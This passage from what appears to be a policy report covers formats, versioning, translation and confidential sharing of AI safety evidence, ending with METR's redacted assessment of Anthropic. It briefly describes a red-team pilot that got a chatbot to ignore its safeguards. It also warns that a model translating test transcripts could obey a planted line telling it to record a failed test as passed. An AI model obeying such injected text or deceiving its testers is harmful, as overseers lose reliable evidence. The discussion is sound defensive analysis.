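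Buscemi and colleagues tried part of the software in a real sandbox project, on an Italian start-up's chatbot that helps organisations write data protection assessments. They tried to make the chatbot ignore its safeguards, and they measured how well it completed the assessments in different languages. The attempts to bypass the safeguards succeeded often enough that the developers added protections. A second run showed an improvement, though the paper gives no figures. The software's report became an appendix to the official exit report.

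| Part of the software | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Shared data model | Fits results from ten plug-ins, and worked unchanged in the pilot |
| Dashboard and report generator | Worked in the pilot |
| Running tests inside the software | Not part of the pilot |
| Description of the AI system, written by a language model | Internal use only, with no measured error rate |
| Tamper-evident log | Covers two components, but produced no logs in the pilot |
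| Specialised fields and new kinds of AI system | Not tested |

The data model's most distinctive feature is that it combines tests with manual checklists, but both pilot tests were automated, so the pilot provides little evidence about that combination. The team that designed the data model also checked that the ten plug-ins fit it.

Technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same pilot results differently. Buscemi and colleagues accept that their software can't weigh findings or decide what deserves testing. A company may also influence which tests are run and avoid those it expects to fail. The software partly addresses this by including the selection of tests in the report, so the authority can see which tests are missing.

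### Structured arguments, prose reports and box-ticking

Developers now publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, long reports on a new model's risks and what the developer did about them. The argument about the filters might be scattered across such a report, with the hacking score in one chapter, the evasion test in another, the model version in a footnote, and the assumption about attackers left unstated. A careful reader could reconstruct the argument, but each reader would have to repeat the work and might do it differently.

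Prose is better than structured formats for recording doubts and surprises, because a developer can describe strange behaviour that no schema has a field for, quote a transcript and explain why the staff disagreed about it. GSN, by contrast, limits each claim to one sentence, and its standard lists an "essay in the box" as a common error.

The main objection to structure is that it encourages box-ticking. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what a company had already decided. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Automatic checks could make box-ticking worse, because a developer that knows the auditor's software looks for unsupported claims can attach a weak test to each one.

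But box-ticking is common in prose too. In 1990 NIST reviewed US agencies' security plans for their computer systems. FedRAMP quotes a passage in which NIST said it could not tell whether the plans were real planning documents or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

Feakins and colleagues think the timing of a safety argument matters more than its notation. They criticise AI safety cases that rely mostly on tests of a finished model, and contrast them with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not just because they pass a final test. A developer who starts the argument before training can still change what they build when they find a gap, whereas just before release it is easiest to reword the claim.

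They also object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because the method depends on arguments suited to the particular system. This is a reason to standardise the elements and links of a safety case, as SACM does, but not its claims. A regulator that prescribed 50 claims for every model would receive responses to all 50, including some that did not matter for the model in question.

For now, the best arrangement is probably a prose report with a short structured index. The index would list each main claim with its evidence records, the model version tested and the assumptions behind the claim. It would show that the test in the example was outdated, and the developer could write it without learning all of SACM. The auditor should publish the results of the automatic checks separately from their own conclusion, and give written reasons for accepting or rejecting each main claim.

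## Keeping formats and translators current as AI systems change

In the safety case above, one test record was out of date because the developer had since released a new version of the model. Formats and translators also go out of date, and the work needed to update them depends on what has changed.

### New models, new evidence and new schema versions

When a developer replaces a model but keeps its name, the record's fields stay the same and no translator fails, so readers could mistakenly combine results for two different models. Batzner and colleagues ask contributors to Every Eval Ever, the common format for evaluation results, to use the exact model name from the company's API. Some of these names include a date, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, but others, such as `gemini-2.5-pro`, do not. If Google changed the model behind `gemini-2.5-pro`, old and new results would have the same identifier.

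The test date would help separate them, but that field is optional. The only required date is when the record was created, which may be months after the test if somebody copied the score from a paper. The schema could require a test date whenever the model's name doesn't include a date.

Tests can also change while keeping the same name. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's software, gives each test its own version, separate from the collection's. UK Government BEIS's *Versioning and Changelog Policy* uses the example of StrongREJECT, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests. A correction to how the test selects the model that grades the answers comes with a new version, 2-B. Scores from before and after such a correction may not be comparable, even if the tested model is the same.

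A new kind of evidence needs more work, because the schema may have nowhere to put it. Early language-model tests mostly produced one answer per question, whereas tests of agents produce transcripts. Every Eval Ever handles this with an `interaction_type` field. A `single_turn` record must have an `output` and must not have `messages`, while the opposite applies to an `agentic` record. A recipient whose software reads only `output` would find nothing in an agent's record, so it needs new code and probably a new database table.

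The schema will likely need to change next to support tests that involve several models. Its `model_info` block describes one model, but some products use a router to send each question to whichever of several models suits it. A contributor to the EvalEval Coalition's July 2026 review asked about this and was told that support would come once the schema was more modular.

A schema can also change when the underlying evidence stays the same. One contributor to the same review suggested renaming `eval_library` to `eval_harness`. The new name might be clearer, but maintainers would have to edit every translator that reads or writes the field, and recipients would get no new information.

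### Counting the updates

Suppose ten developers each change their record-keeping four times a year, and all report to the same six recipients. With direct translation, each change affects six translators, which makes 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 updates a year. With a common format, each developer updates only its own pre-processor, which makes 40 updates. If the common format itself has two new versions a year, and each affects all ten pre-processors and six post-processors, that adds 32 updates, for a total of 72.

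For D developers, R recipients, *n* changes per developer and *s* schema versions a year, the totals are

direct translation: *n* × D × R

common format: *n* × D + *s* × (D + R)

The common format loses its advantage if the schema changes very often, if developers rarely change anything, or if most developers report to only one body.

| Situation | Updates with direct translation | Updates with a common format |
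|---|---|---|
| The example above | 240 | 72 |
| The schema changes 13 times a year | 240 | 248 |
| Each developer changes its records once in two years | 30 | 37 |
| Each developer reports to two of the six recipients | 80 | 72 |
| Each developer reports to one of the six recipients | 40 | 72 |

An update may take longer when the schema changes than when a developer renames a field. In the original example, the common format still needs less work unless a schema update takes more than 6.25 times as long as an ordinary one. The 32 schema updates are also a maximum, because a developer can ignore a new version that only adds optional fields. If each recipient also changes its database once a year, direct translation needs 60 more updates and a common format needs six more.

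An annual total doesn't show when the work is due. A broken direct translator interrupts one exchange, but a new schema version can interrupt every exchange on the same day. Recipients should therefore accept the old version for some months after the new one appears, even though this means maintaining two post-processors.

Programmers who connect software to language models already struggle to keep translators current. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own format for requests and answers, and Ding (2026) notes in *LLM-Rosetta* that adapters between pairs of formats go out of date when the companies change their formats. Ding built a converter that translates through a neutral format, handles four company formats and is in use at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. This was a relatively easy case, since Ding found that the formats differ mainly in syntax and express much the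 same things. Evaluation scores are harder to convert because two testers can mean different things by the same word.

### NIST's timetable and the pace of model releases

STEP's first release took ten years. NIST has moved much faster with its AI documentation templates. It announced the project in March 2025, published an outline that September and released a full draft in July 2026, 16 months after the announcement. According to NIST, the people it consulted wanted standards developed quickly enough to keep up with AI without losing rigour.

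The draft has several steps to go before it becomes a standard. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to publish a final version, which it will submit to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the US in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes the document and the international committee accepts it, the usual consensus process begins, and the text may change again. Amironesei and Dunietz say that NIST does not expect to maintain the document afterwards. A developer who finds a field missing in 2029 would probably have to raise it with an international committee.

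NIST also saved time by postponing some of the hardest work. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) left most of the detailed guidance on filling in each field for later, possibly in a second standard. This is reasonable when the subject is changing quickly, because headings such as "training" and "evaluation" will probably stay useful for years, and the details can go into profiles, which people can revise without reopening the main document.

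Developers released models much faster than NIST moved from its announcement to its draft. OpenAI alone released at least four in that time. The OpenAI model names in Every Eval Ever's contributor guide carry the dates 20 November 2024 for a version of GPT-4o, 16 April 2025 for o3 and 7 August 2025 for GPT-5, gaps of about five and four months. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were both in use by April 2026.

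But few of these releases required a new schema. A record for GPT-5 can use the same fields as one for GPT-4o. Schemas have to change when developers start to produce a different kind of evidence, which happens less often than they release models. A committee that takes two years to update a schema could keep up with the headings, but probably not with the details of how to record an agent's work.

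### A small core and extension fields

Every Eval Ever uses several common methods to limit the damage from change. The first is to require little information, because any required field could later turn out to be wrong. Seven of a record's nine possible top-level fields are required, but most of the details inside them are optional.

Information without a field of its own can go into `additional_details`, an extension field that appears in several places in a record. The developers of Drupal, open-source software for building websites, chose the Every Eval Ever schema as a common format for test results from several of Drupal's AI modules. According to Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*, they first planned to put their own information in a top-level block called `x_drupal`. Version 0.2.2 of the schema forbids top-level fields that it does not define, so they moved the information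 into `additional_details`, which worked in a trial.

The difference looks like this (the values and the names inside the blocks are invented). A validator would reject a record with this block at the top level:

```json
"x_drupal": { "site_version": "11.2" }
```

It would accept the same information here:

```json
"eval_library": {
  "name": "ai_eval",
  "version": "1.0",
  "additional_details": { "drupal_site_version": "11.2" }
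}
```

A ban on unknown fields catches spelling mistakes. Without it, a developer could write `evaluation_timestmap`, the record would pass validation, and the recipient would conclude that the developer had not given a date. But if the next version of the schema adds a top-level field for safeguards, a validator for version 0.2.2 will reject every record that uses it, even if the recipient has no interest in safeguards.

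Ding's converter also has extension fields, which can optionally hold each company's private fields so that a message can go into the neutral format and back to the same company's format unchanged. By default, the converter discards the private fields because another company's software could not use them.

Extension fields can make later standardisation harder. Suppose one evaluator records whether the filters were on as `filters`, and another as `safeguards_enabled`, both under `additional_details`. If the maintainers later define a proper field, recipients will have to look for the information in three places. A public list of extension names in use would prevent some of this duplication and show the maintainers which information people need most.

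### Version numbers and records that nobody overwrites

Every record lists the schema version it follows, and an old record stays valid under its own version. A recipient can either read every version or upgrade old records to the newest, which is usually simpler. With five versions, four small programs are enough, since each one converts a record to the next version and the recipient can run them in sequence. Batzner and colleagues promise such programs "where possible", but a proposal for upgrade software was still awaiting approval in July 2026.

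An upgrade can't add facts that nobody recorded. If a new version requires the state of the safeguards, the upgrade program has to enter "unknown" for every old record. Contributors have not decided whether "unknown" should be the standard entry for all missing text and numbers. It is awkward for numbers because a numeric field can't hold the word, and a zero would look like a measurement.

Contributors may not edit a record once the project has accepted it, because someone may already have used it in an analysis. Under the proposed rules, a contributor who finds a mistake submits a new record. The old record stays in the collection with a `superseded_by` field that points to the new one, which points back. If the source data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a short reason, but do not delete it. A regulator that followed the same rules could show years later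 which evidence it had when it made a decision.

The proposal has a small gap. Adding `superseded_by` to an old record changes that record, and the field is not one of the nine top-level fields that version 0.2.2 permits. Keeping corrections and retractions in a separate list would be cleaner because it would leave the original file unchanged.

Batzner and colleagues also describe how they would handle a dispute, though none had arisen when they wrote. In their example, a contributor copies an agent's scores from a public leaderboard, and the agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated version of the testing software. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new result. They would not decide which score was right, which is sensible for a research collection, but a regulator would eventually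 have to decide.

### Who approves a change to the schema

Every Eval Ever has core maintainers, contributors and volunteer reviewers. The maintainers can approve small changes, such as a new optional field, at any time. A change that would break existing records goes through a public proposal, a discussion and a written decision. The maintainers try to agree, and if they can't, they record a majority decision along with the objections to it.

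This process can add a field far sooner than an international committee could, but it has no deadline. At the time of the July review, contributors had resolved none of the 79 comments on version 0.2.2. Volunteers may also be reluctant to settle dull questions such as what to call a field, although every translator depends on the answers. A regulator that relied on the schema would have good reason to pay for a maintainer and ask for fixed release dates, such as the two a year in the example above.

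### Matching fields with language models

Language models could do much of this work. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents make any two digital services far easier to connect. Given two schemas, an agent can work out which fields correspond and write a program to convert data between them. If a service has no programming interface, the agent can fill in its web pages as a person would. If a format changes, the agent can write a new translator. If they are right, needing 240 updates a year is no longer a strong reason to build a common format.

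The best recent results support them. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) used GPT-5.2 to combine public datasets about video games, companies and music. The model matched the columns of nine tables to three target schemas and found all 67 correct pairs. Two of the tables had column names such as "Attribute_1", so it had to infer the meaning from the values. A conventional program that compared column names had an F1 score of 0.32, where 1 means no missed or mistaken matches.

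Matching cost about two cents per case study, so matching all 240 updates would cost about $5. Setting up the whole process, which included finding duplicate records and resolving conflicts, took 1.9 hours and about $9 per case, compared with at least 19 hours of human work.

These schemas were fairly easy, with five to ten columns per table and one target for each column. The data were also public, so the model may have seen them in training. *ConStruM* (2026) had much worse results when it used GPT-4.1 to match the fields of medical databases to a common medical schema. About 62% of 155 choices were correct for a hospital database, and 68% of 38 for a database of synthetic patients. GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5.2, which may explain part of the gap, but medical schemas are also larger and more specialised.

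Model documentation is probably closer to the easy case, since the European Commission's form has only about three dozen items and most have clear names. But some matches that look obvious are wrong. For example, the Commission's box for intended or restricted uses doesn't match a list of intended uses, because the box can also include restricted ones.

Language models are also good at recognising when two records describe the same thing, which would help with duplicate incident reports and inconsistent model names. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tests this on entries from sanctions lists. Models from early 2023 had F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.94, rising to between 0.98 and 0.99 for models from late 2025.

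### Converting the values

A translator has to match fields between sources and also convert the values in them, since one source might give a car's engine size as 1000 cubic centimetres and another as 1.0 litres. In *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (2026), Monka, Anantharam and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch found that a language model reliably picked the right fields but was unreliable at writing the conversion. It sometimes left out a necessary step, and sometimes wrote one that destroyed information.

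They then built a difficult test where the most similar-looking record was always the wrong match. The model had to find the right one among about 12,000 records.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the columns | 0.19 |
| Only the relevant columns | 0.32 |
| The relevant columns, with values converted to a common form | 0.08 |
| The same, but only candidates that satisfied fixed rules | 0.66 |

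Most of the improvement came from the rules, which might require, for example, that engine sizes agree after conversion. Using a larger model did not make up for leaving out the rules. Even with them, 27% of the answers were wrong, mostly where information the rules needed was missing. When Bosch used the method, it cut experts' work to about a seventh of what spreadsheets had required, but experts still had to supply conversions that the model left out.

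Extracting values from prose has a similar weakness. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema to fill in. GPT-5.4 produced valid files 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its files were right in every field. The older GPT-4.1 did almost as well, with 78.3% of values correct. The best result on written text alone was 83%, compared with 24% on meeting transcripts.

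The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong if the expected answer was "American". The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Newer models with reasoning on would probably do better, but small error rates still add up over a whole form. If a model gets each of 36 items right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the form without a mistake only 70% of the time (0.99<sup>36</sup>).

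Stricter demands for valid files may not help. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared five ways of instructing 22 models. Instructions that helped weaker models produce valid structure also increased errors in meaning. This leaves the recipient worse off, because a validator can catch invalid files but not errors in meaning.

### Invented values for missing fields

The risk of a wrong value is highest when the source has no value. If a schema requires a temperature and the developer never recorded one, a language model can satisfy the validator only by making one up. It might enter 1.0 or 0, both of which would look plausible. Ordinary programs can make the same mistake, like the converter that gives unscored items a zero. But a programmer can find and correct the faulty line of code, whereas a language model may invent a different value each time.

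Language models often invent codes and identifiers. When *MTDiag* (2026) prompted a medical language model to match descriptions of illnesses to entries in a standard medical vocabulary, the model confidently produced identifiers that do not exist. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) uses a safer method. A language model may suggest a diagnosis code, but a program looks it up in the official American table of 97,584 codes. If the code is not valid for billing, the program tries to match the name of the diagnosis instead. If that also fails, it keeps the suggestion but flags it as unconfirmed.

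A similar check would work for AI records if someone maintained official lists of model versions, benchmarks and metrics. It would not work for a temperature or a number of attempts, because no list can show which value a tester used. For those fields, the translator should have to quote the passage that contains the value, or write "unknown" if there isn't one.

Models may also fill a gap with information from the wrong date. When Steiner and Bizer asked GPT-5.2 to confirm facts about companies, it tended to give current revenues and headquarters, although the datasets described an earlier year. A translator could make the same mistake with an incident report by describing a company's current safeguards instead of those in place when the incident happened.

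### The cost of checking

The figures above mostly leave out the work needed to check a translator before a regulator relies on it. For example, Steiner and Bizer's comparison of 1.9 hours with 19 hours excludes the time people spent labelling the data used to test both methods.

Suppose a regulator wants to be fairly sure that a translator gets fewer than 1% of values wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 values would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). So a reviewer who compares 300 randomly chosen values with the original and finds no mistakes has reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. At a minute per value, this check would take about five hours.

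| | Direct translation | Common format |
|---|---|---|
| Updates a year | 240 | 72 |
| Hours of checking | 1,200 | 360 |

A language model might write all these translators for a few dollars, but the 840-hour difference would remain. Reviewers could reduce both figures by testing only the fields that changed. They could also use a second model for the comparison, though it may misread an ambiguous passage in the same way as the first.

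The calculation assumes that the model writes a program, which people then check and use repeatedly. If the model instead translates each record itself, a check of its translations is valid only while the model and its instructions stay the same. The company that runs the model may replace it with another under the same name, and the regulator would then be relying on a translator that nobody had tested.

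Marro and Torr acknowledge many of these risks. They warn that agents may invent mappings or omit critical fields, corrupting data without anyone noticing, and that hostile web pages can trick an agent into taking unintended actions. The second danger is greater than usual for safety evidence, because a test transcript may contain text written by a model that was trying to deceive its testers. A language model translating the transcript has to read that text and might follow a line telling it to record the test as passed, whereas an ordinary program would copy the line like any other.

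### Whether language models make common standards unnecessary

Cheap translators weaken the financial case for a common format. In the main example, the common format saves 168 updates a year. If language models cut the total cost of each update, including checking, by 90%, that saving is worth about 17 updates at the old price, and the common format takes ten times as long to pay for itself. Two developers and three regulators that want to exchange documents next month should probably ask a model to write the translators and have somebody check them.

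But a standard also specifies what the sender must record. If a record omits how the tester calculated perplexity, how many attempts an agent made or whether the filters were on, no language model can reliably infer it. The developer knows these details when the test is run, and a required field ensures that they are recorded. Bosch's results support this, since the rules that improved matching most were useless when the necessary value was missing.

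As a compromise, Marro and Torr suggest using established vocabularies where they exist and language models for the gaps and unusual cases. For AI records, that would mean a short common schema for facts that change how a reader interprets the evidence, such as the exact model version, the safeguards and the definition of each score. Language models could draft the pre-processors, the post-processors and the programs that upgrade old records. They could also handle new kinds of evidence until the schema has fields for them, as long as each translated record keeps a copy of the original. Marro and Torr also recommend that services publish machine-readable lists of changes. If a schema's maintainers did this with every new version, a language model could find the affected translators and propose corrections before any exchange failed.

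## Sharing confidential and hazardous content

The comparisons so far assume that the sender will share every field the receiver can store. In practice, a developer will show some information only to certain readers, and some to nobody outside the company. A common format therefore has to allow for several versions of the same record and for deliberate gaps.

### What can't circulate freely

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. AI records can also contain personal data, and test questions that evaluators want to keep secret.

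| Content | Example | Harm if it gets out | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A cheaper way to train a model | Competitors catch up, and AI development may speed up generally | Until rivals find it too |
| Security weaknesses | A prompt that gets past a filter | Attackers use it | Until the developer fixes it |
| Dangerous scientific detail | A model's correct answer about a pathogen | Someone uses it to build a weapon | Indefinitely |
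| Personal data | Users' chats in a test transcript | Embarrassment, fraud or worse for those users | Usually for as long as the people live |
| Unpublished test items | The 40 hacking exercises and their solutions | Developers train on them, perhaps by accident, and later scores mean little | Until the testers retire the test |

Because these periods differ so much, a mark of "confidential" should come with a date on which somebody reviews it.

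One record can contain several of these. In the hacking test from earlier, the score of 12 out of 40 is probably safe to publish. But the exercises are unpublished test items, the transcripts may show a working attack on real software, and the agent software may be a trade secret. A developer that could only share or withhold the whole record would probably withhold it, so developers need to be able to choose which fields to share.

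Every extra recipient is also another target for attackers. METR (2026), an evaluator that holds confidential material from several developers, had two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up substantial credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. Still, a developer that sends the same secret to six recipients depends on the security of all six, which is a good reason to send each one only what it needs.

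### Three versions of the EU form

The European Commission's Model Documentation Form has a column for each of its three readers, and it also requires some items in more precise form for one reader than for another. The following example applies the form to an invented model.

| Item | Developer's own record | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 252 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
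| Training data | 15.8 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | Nothing |
| Training compute | 2.39 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | Nothing |
| Training energy | 22,140 MWh | 2.2 × 10<sup>4</sup> MWh | 2.2 × 10<sup>4</sup> MWh | Nothing |
| Hardware needed to run the model | One server with eight chips | Nothing | Nothing | Full description |

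The AI Office doesn't receive everything. Its column has no entry for the hardware that customers need, presumably because the Office has no use for that information.

According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code of Practice, the AI Office must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for strictly necessary items. Recipients must respect trade secrets and protect the information with adequate cybersecurity. A downstream company can ask for more than its column contains if it needs the information to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The developer should answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, but may still protect its trade secrets. These extra requests can lead to many more than three versions, so a developer would be wise to log who received which.

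A shared schema could produce all of them from one record. Each field would have a release rule, such as this one for training compute (the names are only an illustration):

```json
{
  "field": "training_compute",
  "unit": "floating point operations",
  "release": {
    "ai_office": { "significant_figures": 2 },
    "national_authority": { "round_down_to": "power of ten" },
    "downstream": "withhold"
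  }
}
```

When a request arrives, the developer's software picks out the requested items, applies the rule for that recipient and writes a new file. It must leave the exact value out of this file, because anyone can recover a value that the software has only hidden from view. As with Evaluation Cards, versions from one record can't contradict one another.

The rules have to be exact. The form has developers report compute "up to its order of magnitude", which people could read in two ways. A model that took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would be reported as 10<sup>24</sup> if its developer rounds down to a power of ten, but as 10<sup>25</sup> if its developer rounds to the nearest one. The threshold for the EU's stricter duties is also 10<sup>25</sup>, so two honest developers could put similar models on opposite sides of it.

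The schema also needs a separate value for "withheld". The form already uses "N/A" for questions that don't apply, such as the hardware for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. If a developer also wrote "N/A" for a secret, the reader would think the question didn't apply.

### What comparing versions can reveal

Rounding one field does little good if a related field gives the answer away. National authorities learn only that the invented model took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which under the rounding rule above could mean anything from 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to just under 10 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But they get the energy to two significant figures. One megawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> joules. Suppose the developer's chips, with their cooling, perform between 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per joule. The compute then lies between

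22,000 × 3.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>

22,000 × 3.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>

An official can calculate from the two figures and narrow a tenfold range to a twofold one. This probably does no harm, because the official has to keep both figures confidential, but publishing them would let competitors work out most of what the rounding hides.

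Successive versions of a document can leak information too. If downstream companies see the parameter range move from 50–100 billion to 100–500 billion after a minor update, they can guess that the model has close to 100 billion parameters. If the document's version number goes up while every visible field stays the same, they know something hidden has changed.

### Access rules and sharing labels

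The simplest technical protection is field-level access control. The record stays in a database, and each recipient has an account with a role, such as "national authority". When someone opens the record, the software returns only the fields that person's role permits and logs the request. The owner can later withdraw access.

This doesn't control what people do with a field once they have read it, and it doesn't detect confidential information written in prose. For example, the form's description of the training process goes to national authorities, so a developer who writes there that training took 90 days on 8,000 chips has disclosed roughly the number hidden in the compute field.

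Sharing labels are instructions to people who already have the information. In the Traffic Light Protocol, which computer security teams use, red means only the named recipients may have the information, amber means they may share it with colleagues and clients who need it, green means it may circulate within their professional community, and clear means anyone may have it. Software can check the label and stop an employee from accidentally emailing a red field to a client, but an employee who wants to leak the field can retype it.

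Labels are also easy to lose in translation. If a regulator's database has no column for them, a post-processor will deliver the text without its label, and the next reader will not know to handle it carefully. A conforming post-processor should therefore reject any file whose labels it cannot store.

### Signatures and commitments

A digital signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since. The issuer's software computes a hash of the file, a short code of the kind Batzner and colleagues used to match test items, and encodes the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature does not conceal the record's contents or show that they are true.

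A signature becomes invalid if anything in the file changes, however trivial. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) gives the same warning about hashes of training data, which change with the wording even if the meaning doesn't. A signature on the neutral file therefore doesn't cover the entry that a post-processor creates from it, so the receiver has to keep the signed original as well.

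An ordinary signature has another drawback for confidential records. If the developer deletes one secret field before passing the record on, the signature no longer matches. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, in *RFC 9901*, define an internet standard that solves this for JSON records. An earlier draft, IETF's *SD-JWT* (2025), gives the example of a person who shows an address to one reader and a birth date to another, from the same signed document. For the hacking test, it would work like this:

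1. An outside evaluator writes the record. For each field that the developer may want to hide, the evaluator's software generates a random value, called a salt.
2. The software computes a hash from the salt, the field's name and its value together, and puts this hash into the record instead of the field.
3. The evaluator signs the record and gives it to the developer, along with the salts, names and values.
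4. The developer sends a regulator the signed record, plus the salt, name and value of the score.
5. The regulator's software checks the signature, computes the hash of those three items and looks for it in the record. If it is there, the score is the one the evaluator wrote.

The signed part might look like this, with labels in place of real hashes, in a layout that follows OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*:

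```json
{
  "model": "example-model-1",
  "exercises": 40,
  "safeguards": "off",
  "_sd": [
    "digest_for_score",
    "digest_for_agent_software",
    "digest_for_transcripts"
  ]
}
```

To reveal the score, the developer adds `["salt1", "score", 0.3]`.

A test with 40 exercises has only 41 possible scores, so without the salt, anyone could compute all 41 hashes and see which one matched.

Each hash in the list is a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) writes this as *com* ← Commit(*m*; *ρ*), where *m* is the message and *ρ* the random value, and requires two properties. Hiding means *com* reveals nothing about *m*. Binding means nobody can feasibly open the same *com* to a different message.

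Selective disclosure leaves several problems unsolved. The developer chooses what to reveal, so it could show a good score while hiding that the filters were on. The evaluator can prevent this by leaving such fields readable, as with `exercises` and `safeguards` above. The method also can't reveal a rounded value, because a commitment to 2.39 × 10<sup>25</sup> opens to exactly that number. The issuer must commit to 10<sup>25</sup> separately, and a national authority can't tell whether the two agree. A recipient who leaks a signed field also gives away proof that it is genuine.

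For large collections, a single hash can commit the developer to everything. In a Merkle tree, software hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses such trees to let a checker inspect single positions in a model's parameters, or in the trace of its computation, without seeing the rest. Test transcripts would work the same way. With 10,000 of them, the developer could open any one by supplying it with 14 other hashes. An auditor could wait until the developer has committed to the whole set and then ask for 100 at random. If 3% of the transcripts contradict the developer's summary, the sample will include at least one of these with probability

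1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 95%

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes an insurance company that could pass an audit and then switch to another model. Committing to a model prevents the switch, but in the paper's workflow the company sees the audit data before it commits, so it could fit its model to that data.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced method, let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a bank proves that its declared credit-scoring model produced certain scores, without disclosing the model. The auditor still has to check where the input data came from, whether the proved statement is the one the regulator cares about, and whether the bank uses that model in practice. A developer could similarly prove that a committed compute figure is below 10<sup>25</sup>, but the proof would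 not show that the figure is accurate.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

All these tools assume that the owner has agreed to release something. In late 2026, METR and Anthropic had a harder case, in which the owner withheld most of the important material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took 11 weeks and about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80%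 of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

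Readers can still examine the benchmark scores. By METR's main estimate, these rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The public evidence is therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling of the rate, and readers have to trust METR on much of the rest.

An earlier Anthropic document shows how much small differences between versions can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report from August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that it was plausible the company exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers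 more than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, so a release rule that lets the sender choose between them gives the sender a lot of influence over how the reader reacts.

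A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic on 27 November to supply the full report or explain each redaction, as Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December and gave one general reason for all the redactions, commercial sensitivity. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a case against publishing the report does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

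A better format would not have changed Anthropic's decision. The committee lacked permission, and nobody had trouble reading the report's file or matching its fields. A legal power to demand documents would do more, which is why Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Cryptography could not have replaced the missing evidence, because a zero-knowledge proof can confirm a calculation but not a judgement, and according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

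A format could have helped in two smaller ways. If METR had published a salted hash of the unredacted report in November, the committee could check any copy it receives against the text METR wrote. A structured list of redactions, with a reason for each, would have met part of the committee's first request before the committee made it.

### The case for on-site review

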